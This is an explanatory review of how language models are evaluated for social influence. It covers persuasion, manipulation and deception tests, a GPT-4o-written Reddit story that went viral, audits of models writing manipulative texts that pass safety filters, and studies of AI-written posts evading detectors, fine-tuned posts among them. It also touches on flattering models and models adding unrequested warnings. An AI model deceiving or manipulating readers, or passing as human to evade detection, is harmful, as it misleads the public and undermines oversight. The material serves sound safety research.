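# Evaluating language models for social influence as well as harmful output

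## What safety evaluations ask, and what social influence means

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of human writing to produce text. Companies that develop these models test them for safety before release, and so do some governments. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a state research body that began work in November 2023, does this testing. Researchers call these tests evaluations. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which an evaluator picks a risk of harm, defines it in observable terms, measures it, and judges the result against a standard of what is safe enough.

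Most evaluations examine the text a model produces. A growing number of researchers think this leaves out much of how models can affect people, because text that breaks no rules can still attract an audience, change minds or pass for the work of a person who does not exist. Separating three questions makes the disagreement easier to follow: whether an output is harmful, whether a model can bring about some outcome, and whether it tends to try.

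### Output, capability and propensity

An output-level evaluation judges a model by whether its text is harmful, false or against policy. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one. Staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded these to make a large collection, put them to a variety of models, and had another language model sort each reply as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. Nobody in the test read the advice or acted on it. The method is fast and easy to repeat, but the Institute acknowledges that it is narrow, since it covers a single text reply and measures only whether the model complies.

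Even when an evaluation measures only harm, its result can depend on whether it considers the reader. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had a language model score the safety of each reply twice, once with no information about the user and once with a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the score for identical replies from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). They did not validate the scoring model against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

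A capability evaluation measures what a model can achieve when it, or its user, tries. In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays a target holding $100. They talk for up to ten rounds, and the score is the money that changes hands. The score depends entirely on what the target does, so no single message has to look harmful. Capability evaluators put effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the model's strongest performance. They also need a human baseline, a measure of how well people do at the same task under the same conditions. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with the tools they already had.

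Propensity is how often a model does something without anyone pushing it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits propensity by generating everyday conversations between users and models, then searching the models' side for persuasive techniques that nobody requested. Willingness, a related measure, is what a model will do on request. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) count a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. They found many models frequently willing to argue for harmful causes, including incitement and radicalisation, although the same models always refused direct requests for help with those causes.

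Scores that appear to measure a model's capability often depend heavily on its willingness to do the task. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, a model had to write misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, and a second model then read the evidence and answered the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it, which lowered its score. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that defended the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. The original score therefore greatly understated its ability to persuade the second model, though the 91% may not hold for people. Developers can avoid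 this problem by testing a model before its final safety training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

The same separation applies well beyond persuasion. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that a model can fail a task because of a tendency, such as a taste for risk, rather than a lack of skill. The paper extends item response theory to cover tendencies as well as ability. This statistical method for scoring tests models the chance of a right answer as an S-shaped curve that rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendency led to predictable differences in performance.

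### One post, three answers

Suppose a user asks a model for a story to post on a forum where strangers judge other people's family quarrels. The model writes a first-person account of a woman who refuses to give up her late mother's ring for her brother's engagement. The story contains no insults, dangerous instructions or claims about real people, so an output-level evaluation correctly passes it.

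An evaluator cannot tell from the text alone whether the model can win an audience. They would have to show the story to readers, count how many respond and how many suspect a machine wrote it, and compare the figures with those for stories that people wrote for the same forum. *Can LLMs Shape Online Discourse?* reports that one AI-written Reddit post drew 1.3 million views, but a single success proves little about the model, since luck and the platform's ranking system also affect how many people see a post.

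Propensity needs another test, because the user ordered a story that would win sympathy, and the post is therefore almost no evidence of what the model does unasked. An evaluator might give the model the facts of a quarrel, ask for a fair summary, and check whether the summary leans towards the narrator. A model could be very good at winning sympathy on request but never do it otherwise, or it could try constantly and fail. The post's passing the output-level check is compatible with either case, and with a model that is neither able nor inclined to win sympathy.

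### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and deception

Social influence, broadly defined, is any effect on what people attend to, believe, feel or do. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, defines influence slightly more narrowly, as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Effects on attention also count, because a post that a million people read takes up their time and pushes other posts down the page, even if it changes no one's opinion.

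The Institute's team divides the ability to influence into three kinds. Deception is the ability to misinform a user deliberately and strategically. Persuasion is the ability to convince users directly to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking is the ability to produce text that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. In practice these overlap. A system may lie to persuade someone, or use the rapport it has built to make an argument more convincing.

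*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, classifies influence by how it works. It uses "persuasion" as the general term for influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, is open about its goal, and leaves the other person free to weigh the case. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. For example, a food supplement seller who shows a customer a sound trial is using rational persuasion. Telling a worried parent that the offer ends tonight and that good mothers do not hesitate is manipulation, and inventing the trial is deception. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, is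 not a form of manipulation.

Gausen treats deception as separate from persuasion, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a form of persuasion, so a result about "persuasion" may or may not include lies, depending on who reports it. The border between honest and manipulative persuasion is also unclear. In their research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) point to the selective use of facts, where every statement is true but the selection misleads.

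The word "deliberately" is harder to apply, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. One response, which Jones and Bergen discuss, is to set aside mental states and call any output deceptive if it is false or leads people to believe something false. This definition relies only on what can be observed, but it groups a model's ordinary factual errors with misleading answers that serve a goal. Jones and Bergen therefore reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers when instructions or rewards favour truth, and gives false ones when they favour falsehood. An evaluator can test for this by changing the instructions or rewards and seeing whether the answers change, without taking a view on what the model intends.

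Such definitions also determine what counts as harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), the framework behind the later Google DeepMind work, separates process harm, which comes from how someone was influenced, from outcome harm, which comes from the results. Manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm, since a person may act on an honest argument and end up worse off. The story about the ring shows how checking outputs can miss process harm. Readers come away believing that a real woman had a real quarrel, which is deception by Jones and Bergen's definition, but a filter would not flag any sentence in the story.

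### The stages between a text and an action

Influence through a public text has five stages. A model writes the text; readers, moderators and detection software take it for a person's work; people see it; some of them change a belief; and some of those people act on it. Each stage has its own measure. Undetected synthetic authorship is AI-written text that passes as human-written. Audience reach is the number of real people who see, follow or engage with content without being paid to. A persuasion effect is the average difference in attitude or action between people who received a message and a control group that did not.

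Separating reach from persuasion is worthwhile because the number of people a message shifts depends on both. A message that shifts one reader in a hundred and reaches a million people shifts ten thousand. A message ten times as persuasive with an audience of a thousand shifts a hundred. When researchers pay every participant to read the text, they measure the persuasion effect but fix the reach by design, so they cannot tell from the experiment which message would shift more people.

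Changing people's beliefs also doesn't always change their actions. In the public policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked with a model were more likely to agree to sign a petition than people who read static information cards, but the researchers found no significant difference in donations. A text can also influence people without passing through every stage. Many participants in those experiments changed their minds although they knew they were talking to an AI. Passing as human matters most when readers would discount or remove a text if they knew an AI wrote it.

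### The three-layer proposal of 2023

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers. Their proposal is the best-known version of the idea that safety tests should consider the people around a model as well as the model itself. They borrowed the reasoning from safety engineering. Engineers once checked each part of a system separately and judged the whole by the combined results, but this approach fails where people and software interact with a great deal of freedom.

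The paper's worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how likely a system is to produce factually incorrect text. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator examines whether people are misled, which depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether the product labels synthetic content clearly. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator examines effects on public knowledge and on trust in shared media, which depend heavily on a society's habits of sharing information and on whether it has institutions that check facts. Some effects appear only at this layer because they are too small to detect in any single user but add up across millions. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once. In the paper's words, testing at the capability layer is "critical, but insufficient" on its own.

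The 2023 term "capability" can mislead, because that layer includes checks for toxic or false output as well as tests of skill, while a model's ability to change a person's mind, a capability in the ordinary sense, appears only at the human interaction layer. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary of the proposal, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) assign main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to do the work: model developers for capability, application makers and public authorities for human interaction, and wider public bodies for systemic impact. The company that holds a model before its release therefore has primary responsibility only for the layer that involves no users. Most of the evaluations that the team could find were also at that layer: 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

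In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to more than 200 evaluations and found the same shortage of tests involving people or institutions. Studies of human interaction have since grown much larger. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and the AI Security Institute studies that Gausen describes had nearly 100,000 in total.

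## How output checks work and why they can miss influence

Output-level evaluation happens before and after a model's release. Before release, evaluators send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. After release, developers and online platforms run software on individual texts to decide which ones to block. Evaluators, developers and platforms increasingly use a second language model to classify text as harmful or not.

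### How a text gets its verdict

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models refuse to write state propaganda. Each week the researchers' software collects about a million articles and posts from sources linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. A language model rates each claim's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sample 50 highly rated claims. They then ask 17 models to write a social media post supporting each claim, wording the request in four ways.

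Another model judges whether each reply contains text that someone could post, whether that text still makes the claim, whether it makes the claim more or less harmful, and whether it warns readers that the claim is false or doubtful. The model being tested has complied if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it more harmful. Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B. The judge's main verdict matched human labels 92.3% of the time.

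A model can score well on this test without recognising propaganda. When the researchers requested posts about uncontroversial facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, Haiku complied only 70% of the time. It tended to add unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 88% of these harmless requests but only 24% of requests for well-documented claims critical of China. Political censorship may therefore explain part of its low compliance with propaganda requests. Quelle and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure whether the posts would change anyone's beliefs.

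A moderation classifier scores finished text. In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, Shafin and Ahmed (2025) applied a widely used classifier, Google's Perspective API, to posts from known propaganda campaigns. It returns a probability between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Shafin and Ahmed counted a post as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. Before scoring, they removed links, emojis and the names of other users, so the classifier received little more than the words. On a sample of 500 English posts, the resulting labels matched those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

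Model judges are more flexible, because an evaluator can write the standard in ordinary language. Kempermann and colleagues used a model judge to rate health and financial advice. It estimated the likelihood and severity of harm, considered the safeguards in the reply, and combined these into a score by a fixed rule. But a judge's verdict depends on the standard. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has separate guidelines for sensitive wording, harmful intent and practical guidance. "I want to hurt him" is unsafe under the intent guideline but safe under the guidance one, while neutral instructions for committing fraud are the reverse.

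Judges are also imprecise about persuasion. Kowal and colleagues found that theirs could detect an attempt to persuade but could not reliably grade its strength. People also have trouble with borderline cases. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) asked three experts to label 102 difficult posts for hostility towards a group. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best of 19 language models reached 0.60 against the experts' majority view. Because experts disagree about such posts, it is hard to say how often a judge is wrong about them.

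### Why text alone cannot show its effect

All of these checks examine text, but a text's effect also depends on who posts it, who reads it, how often it appears and what the poster wants. Suppose a patient and an employee of a local clinic post the same paragraph praising it, and the employee runs thirty accounts. A classifier that receives only the paragraph must label both posts the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. If one in ten people posting the paragraph is a fake patient, a filter that allows it misses every fake, and a filter that blocks it also blocks nine honest patients for each fake. More training data would not help, because the paragraph contains nothing that distinguishes the fake patients from the honest ones.

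The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a document to open. The harm is in the document, which the model writing the email never receives. To refuse every phishing request, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, a disinformation campaign could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which misleading but true information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

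Reddit's volunteer moderators already take purpose into account. One moderator interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) accepted AI-assisted posts "as long as it is not being used deceptively". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a University of Zurich experiment in which people read AI-written comments without knowing they were part of a study. By the moderator's standard, that deception made the comments unacceptable, however reasonable their arguments were.

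Information about readers is also hard to recover from text. Kempermann and colleagues found that a judge rated the same advice as less safe when told that the user was vulnerable. They then added personal details to the users' questions to test whether this made the models' advice safer. The gap between the two ratings did not fully close, whether the details were those users said they would share or those professionals thought most important.

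Many influence campaigns rely on repetition. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) identifies "narrative amplification", which includes mass sharing and the use of influencers, in 42.5% of past incidents. A filter that checks each copy of a message separately has no information about the other copies.

Known propaganda campaigns give some idea of how much a text filter would miss. Shafin and Ahmed examined 56 million posts from 42,405 accounts that Twitter had linked to state campaigns, and a classifier marked only 1.5% as toxic. The toxic posts drew about six times as many likes, reposts and replies as the others, on average, so a filter would have removed some of the most successful material. But they were so few that, by these averages, the remaining posts collected over 90% of all engagement.

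These figures don't measure what share of the influence a filter would stop, because many of the other posts were probably filler. According to *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023), Twitter estimated that only 9% of tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran many fake accounts, were about the election.

Ferrara's analysis of the same organisation avoids part of this problem because other researchers had already sorted its accounts by role. A language-model check for hostility towards groups flagged between 5.4% and 16.7% of posts from accounts whose role was to provoke, but only 1.1% from accounts that passed on news. Ferrara had first selected posts with hostile-looking wording, so the rates across all posts were probably lower. An account that shares ordinary news may still build an audience for a campaign,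 even if none of its posts look hostile.

The argument from context guarantees an error only when honest and deceptive posters use the same words. If deceptive texts differ even slightly from honest ones on average, a classifier can catch some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context. Developers can also check for more kinds of content. The screening model in *AprielGuard* (2025) has categories for influence operations and harmful persuasion, which may help when a user openly states a deceptive purpose.

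Another option is to supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes controlling which users can get specialised knowledge from a model. This works better for dangerous biology than for everyday writing, because knowing who a user is does not show what they will do with a story.

### The Reddit post of August 2024

*Can LLMs Shape Online Discourse?* describes a real case similar to the story of the mother's ring. In August 2024, its author asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a story to post on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The author wanted the story to make readers side with the narrator and attract a lot of engagement. Within a few minutes, the author had picked one of several stories GPT-4o produced, choosing "on instinct", and posted it from a new account.

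The post was trending within hours. Moderators removed it after eleven hours, by which time it had 1.3 million views, 10,522 upvotes and 1,184 comments. About 96% of the votes favoured the narrator, as the author had intended. One commenter suggested that an AI had written the story, and other users downvoted the comment 13 times.

Nothing in the story would have triggered a toxicity filter or broken a content policy. The author concluded that safety researchers had been asking the wrong question, and thought the danger might lie less in the content than in the capability "to succeed in social environments at scale".

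The case shows that harmless-looking AI text can reach a very large audience, but it is much weaker evidence of how capable the model was. A person chose the story from several drafts and knew which community to post it in. There was no human-written story for comparison, and the author acknowledges that one with a similar structure might have done just as well. The author also says that the research would not exist if the post had not gone viral, so the case would look the same even if ninety-nine out of a hundred similar attempts had failed.

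The 96% figure also needs a comparison. A writer can win sympathy simply by making the narrator blameless, and readers in this community may often side with such narrators. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) makes a broader comparison across 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. Posts and comments that detection software identified as AI-written drew about as much engagement as human-written ones, and in a few cases more. On that evidence, the viral post is far from typical of AI text on Reddit.

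The single suspicious comment is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate. The post received roughly one comment for every 1,100 views, so almost nothing is known about what most readers thought, and those who had doubts may have kept quiet. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) suggests that people may be more willing to accuse others of using AI where a community forbids it, and that successful posts may attract more suspicion.

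The moderators removed the post under a rule against parody or satire, which the author takes as a sign that they sensed something wrong but could not tell what. Their reasoning is unknown, but they apparently did not accept the post as a sincere account, even though it was not identified as AI-written.

### The audit of February 2026

In *Beyond Helpful, Harmless, and Honest*, the same author tested whether the finding held beyond one model and one forum. Each of 24 short prompts asked for a text with two apparently conflicting effects on its readers. Most were for public forums, though some involved private messages or fraud. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered each prompt five times, producing 600 outputs. Five openly harmful requests, such as one for targeted harassment, produced another 125 outputs.

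A language model from a different company judged whether the tested model had complied. It did not receive the original prompt, and it checked each output for substantial content and for an explicit refusal. The author reviewed 118 unclear cases by hand. In nearly all of them, the tested model had refused and then offered a milder alternative, which the author counted as a refusal.

The models complied in 447 of the 600 runs, or 74.5%, but never with the openly harmful requests. Compliance ranged from 16% to 97% across models. The author then ran three safety checks on every output. The published flag rates are percentages of all 600 outputs, including 153 refusals. The last column below counts only the outputs in which the model complied.

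| Check | Outputs flagged | Share of all 600 | Share of the 447 compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a list of harmful categories | 4 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 13 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an open question about risk to readers | 58 | 9.7% | 13.0% |

The new rates assume that every flagged text was compliant. This is plausible because none of the checks flagged any of the 125 refusals to the openly harmful requests. The rates rise by about a third but stay low. At least 372 of the 447 compliant texts, or 83%, passed all three checks.

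The correction makes a bigger difference to another of the audit's claims. The audit also ran the same checks on the prompts, and in some cases a judge flagged a request but not the model's response. The audit calls this "laundering", because the harmful purpose is visible in the request but not in the output. In three categories aimed at individuals rather than public forums, the judge with the open question flagged at least 80% of the requests but only 12 of the 75 outputs (16%). However, the models complied with only 27 of the 75 requests. If all 12 flagged outputs were among those 27, the judge caught 44% of the compliant outputs. The purpose does become harder to detect, but much less so than the published figures suggest.

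The low flag rate also does not show that the checks missed a lot of harm, because nobody independently established which of the 447 texts were harmful, and the author accepts that some of the tasks are ordinary creative writing. The 0.9% flag rate partly follows from the design, because the author deliberately left manipulation off the category list on the grounds that deployed tools do not check for it. The control outputs cannot show how well the checks catch harmful text either, because the models refused every openly harmful request and the checks never received a harmful answer to one.

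The audit also reports that 443 of the 447 texts contained no detectable misinformation. The judge with the category list left the same number unflagged, and the author describes no separate fact-check, so the figure is weak evidence that the texts were accurate.

The study measured how readily models write such texts and how well filters detect them, although the author calls it a capability audit. It did not test the texts on readers, so a clumsy attempt at manipulation would count as compliant and could pass all three checks as easily as a skilful one. The author acknowledges this, and doubts that researchers could ethically test the more harmful texts on people.

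### Effects that build up over repeated conversations

Sometimes no single text causes an effect. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) call effects like this interaction harms. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* describes a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student gradually comes to rely on the system for decisions and emotional support.

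Tests of single replies can miss these harms because small effects may accumulate, as when a manager receives slightly biased advice about many job applicants, and some behaviour may not appear until several turns into a conversation. Standard tests also tend to be designed for a single typical user, although models adapt their replies to each user. More fundamentally, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it changed anyone's decision.

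Problems such as flattery can go unnoticed when each reply seems acceptable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found it excessively agreeable. *Can LLMs Shape Online Discourse?* recounts that internal testers had thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's safety evaluations had not caught the problem. One agreeable reply may just be polite, and the pattern becomes clear only when a model also praises bad ideas.

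Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracing the path from a model's behaviour to its effect on a person. An evaluator would choose a realistic situation, such as someone seeking emotional support, and decide which behaviour might cause harm. They would then measure changes in the person's beliefs and feelings, and record actions such as following the model's advice or disclosing private information.

The evidence could come from several sources, each with drawbacks. Records of real conversations show how people use a model, but companies rarely share them, and it is hard to establish causes from them. Controlled experiments can establish causes, but they are expensive and artificial. Researchers can use simulated users for tests that might harm real people, but the simulations can misrepresent the groups they imitate, especially marginalised ones.

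This approach can work alongside text-based checks. If experiments with people show that a pattern of language causes harm, evaluators can search for that pattern automatically. The check would then be based on evidence about readers instead of an assumption about what harmful text looks like. Ibrahim and colleagues offer an argument and design principles but do not measure how much harm current tests miss. They also caution that studies of individuals can overlook changes in institutions and professions.

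### Whether other safeguards fill the gap

One reply is that nobody designed output checks to measure social influence, so a toxicity filter that passes a polite story has worked as intended. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the wider system or the setting where people use it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in work on models, though they think most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model.

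Some developers already look beyond single texts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user asking Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or defrauding advertisers, and reviewers cannot tell which from one click. Anthropic therefore has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, so that human reviewers can spot patterns. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes combining this method with classifiers to find and ban accounts, including one that ran influence networks for several clients. Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), again includes influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted.

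Reviewing accounts can give investigators more evidence than reviewing individual texts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an account may contain hundreds of requests, which investigators can sometimes compare with a campaign that has already appeared online. AI-run campaigns may also leave recognisable traces. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, finds that small models could maintain consistent political personas, and suggests that this consistency could help investigators detect such campaigns.

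But Olejnik's models also ran on ordinary hardware. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no accounts to review, so detection is left to the platforms where the text appears. The Reddit post would also have been hard to catch through account reviews, because it involved a brief request and a single post from a new account. Companies report the operations they found, so their reports cannot show how many they missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulation is hard to detect in practice, which makes it hard to prevent through either monitoring or training.

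Even good monitoring begins only after people have started using a model. In one influence operation, automated accounts answered accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic said the case showed a need for new ways to evaluate influence operations that build relationships and join communities. Developers will have to test a model with people to learn before release how well it can build relationships and join communities.

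## Passing as a human author

Researchers can measure whether AI text passes as a person's work by checking whether readers become suspicious unprompted, asking readers to judge who wrote it, or running detection software. The same text can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that AI writing is "undetectable" means little unless we know who or what tried to detect it.

### What readers suspect on their own

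Forum readers are not told to look out for AI. The commenter who questioned the Reddit story of August 2024 did so unprompted, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies similar remarks by Amazon customers who say in reviews that they think AI wrote the book. These remarks are hard to interpret because some may come from people who use AI often and recognise its style, while others may be wrong.

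A survey can better test whether text passes as human by letting people read it before asking who wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a policy argument by GPT-4o without naming an author. When asked afterwards, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The study had no human-written argument for comparison, so the 31% may have recognised signs of AI writing, or people may suspect any polished text that often. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected AI had written comments labelled as human because the writing seemed too polished. Others suspected a person had written comments labelled as AI because they contained typos and emotional language.

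Passing as human is mainly an issue for posts, comments and reviews, because people in a chat window usually know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. Even in the group that saw no label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

### What readers can tell when asked

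People who are asked to judge whether a text is AI-generated look for clues, so they should do better than they would in daily life. In tests with equal numbers of human and AI texts, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and most people do little better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of AI-generated content, including images. In 17 of them, the researchers were not confident that people could beat chance.

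Even older models can pass as human authors. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people rated how likely news texts were to be AI-written, and the average ratings for human and AI texts were almost identical. Small models that anyone can download did as well as GPT-4o.

Further training can make a model's posts harder to recognise as a machine's. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people to sort tweets into human-written and AI-written. They were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from the standard GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from a version with extra training on real tweets.

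Readers differ widely in how well they detect AI writing, and averages don't show this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research finding that people who use language models every day for writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. When a post is public, one skilled reader can alert everyone else, but the others may ignore the warning, as happened to the downvoted commenter on Reddit.

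Low accuracy on AI texts can also reflect a habit of answering "human", which lowers people's scores on AI texts and raises them on human ones without making them any worse at telling the two apart. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) correctly identified 44.6% of truthful AI texts and 58.6% of fabricated ones. The first figure is below 50%, but does not by itself show that participants were poor at telling AI texts from human ones. The gap between the figures is more informative because it suggests readers are less likely to suspect AI when a text is true. The paper raises the possibility that a campaign could use truthful AI text to build credibility before spreading falsehoods, but does not test it.

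*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which people had particular trouble recognizing AI texts when someone had picked out the best ones, as the Reddit story's author did. Warning participants that some texts might be AI-written did not significantly improve their accuracy but lowered their trust in what they read.

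### How well software can tell

Detection software can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago audit, define both in terms of a score. The detector gives each text a score *s* between 0 and 1, and flags the text if *s* is at or above a threshold *τ*:

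false-positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | human author)

false-negative rate = Pr(*s* < *τ* | AI author)

With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. A school that might punish a student because of a flag would want a higher threshold than a researcher looking for posts to examine.

To audit four AI-text detectors, Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The best detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 1% of human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of AI passages from any model. Of the two other commercial detectors, GPTZero missed up to 7% and OriginalityAI up to 5%, and both did worst on restaurant reviews. The fourth, an older open-source detector, was unusable because it wrongly flagged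 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

These figures are close to best-case because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each detector and genre on the passages they were scoring. A platform would have to choose its thresholds in advance. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. When Jabarian and Imas used fixed thresholds instead, Pangram still made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages.

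The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors. Its human sample had 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain requests. For each of another 297, the model read samples of one author's work and imitated that author.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
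|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10.1% | 25.3% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 10.8% | 24.2% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 29.3% |

The detectors caught nearly all the plain AI text but missed a substantial share of the imitations. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled a passage as part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting those mixed labels as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%.

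Even with no false positives in 495 passages, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6% by a standard statistical rule of thumb, and possibly higher here because each author contributed five passages. On a platform with a million human posts a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 false flags daily.

Most social media posts are far shorter than 500 words, which gives a detector less text to analyze. Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on eleven contested topics, such as Brexit and climate change, and compared them with 11,000 tweets from before March 2022. Each test used equal numbers of human and AI posts. The detector GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time when the standard GPT-4o wrote posts from a description of their topic and stance. When a version with extra training on tweets wrote the posts, GPTZero's accuracy was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

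A detector trained on posts from that version reached 71.6%. A platform would rarely have such posts to train on, because the people running a campaign have no reason to share their model. Posts from a closely related model were a poor substitute. In one test with a small Llama model, training the detector on posts from a near-identical model instead cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 78.2%.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. A classifier trained on equal numbers of human and AI replies was at least 85% accurate for every model. It was still 70–80% accurate after the researchers tried several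 ways of making the replies more lifelike, and they concluded that AI text remains clearly distinguishable from human text.

But their classifier had also trained on examples of the output it was judging. Under that favourable condition the two studies nearly agree, since 71.6% falls within the range Pagan and colleagues found. Short AI posts differ measurably from human ones, but a detector may need examples from the model that wrote them to detect the difference.

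### What a flag is worth

How often a detector's flags are correct depends on both its error rates and the share of texts that are AI-written. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. It flags 400 AI posts and 95 human posts, so about 81% of its flags are correct.

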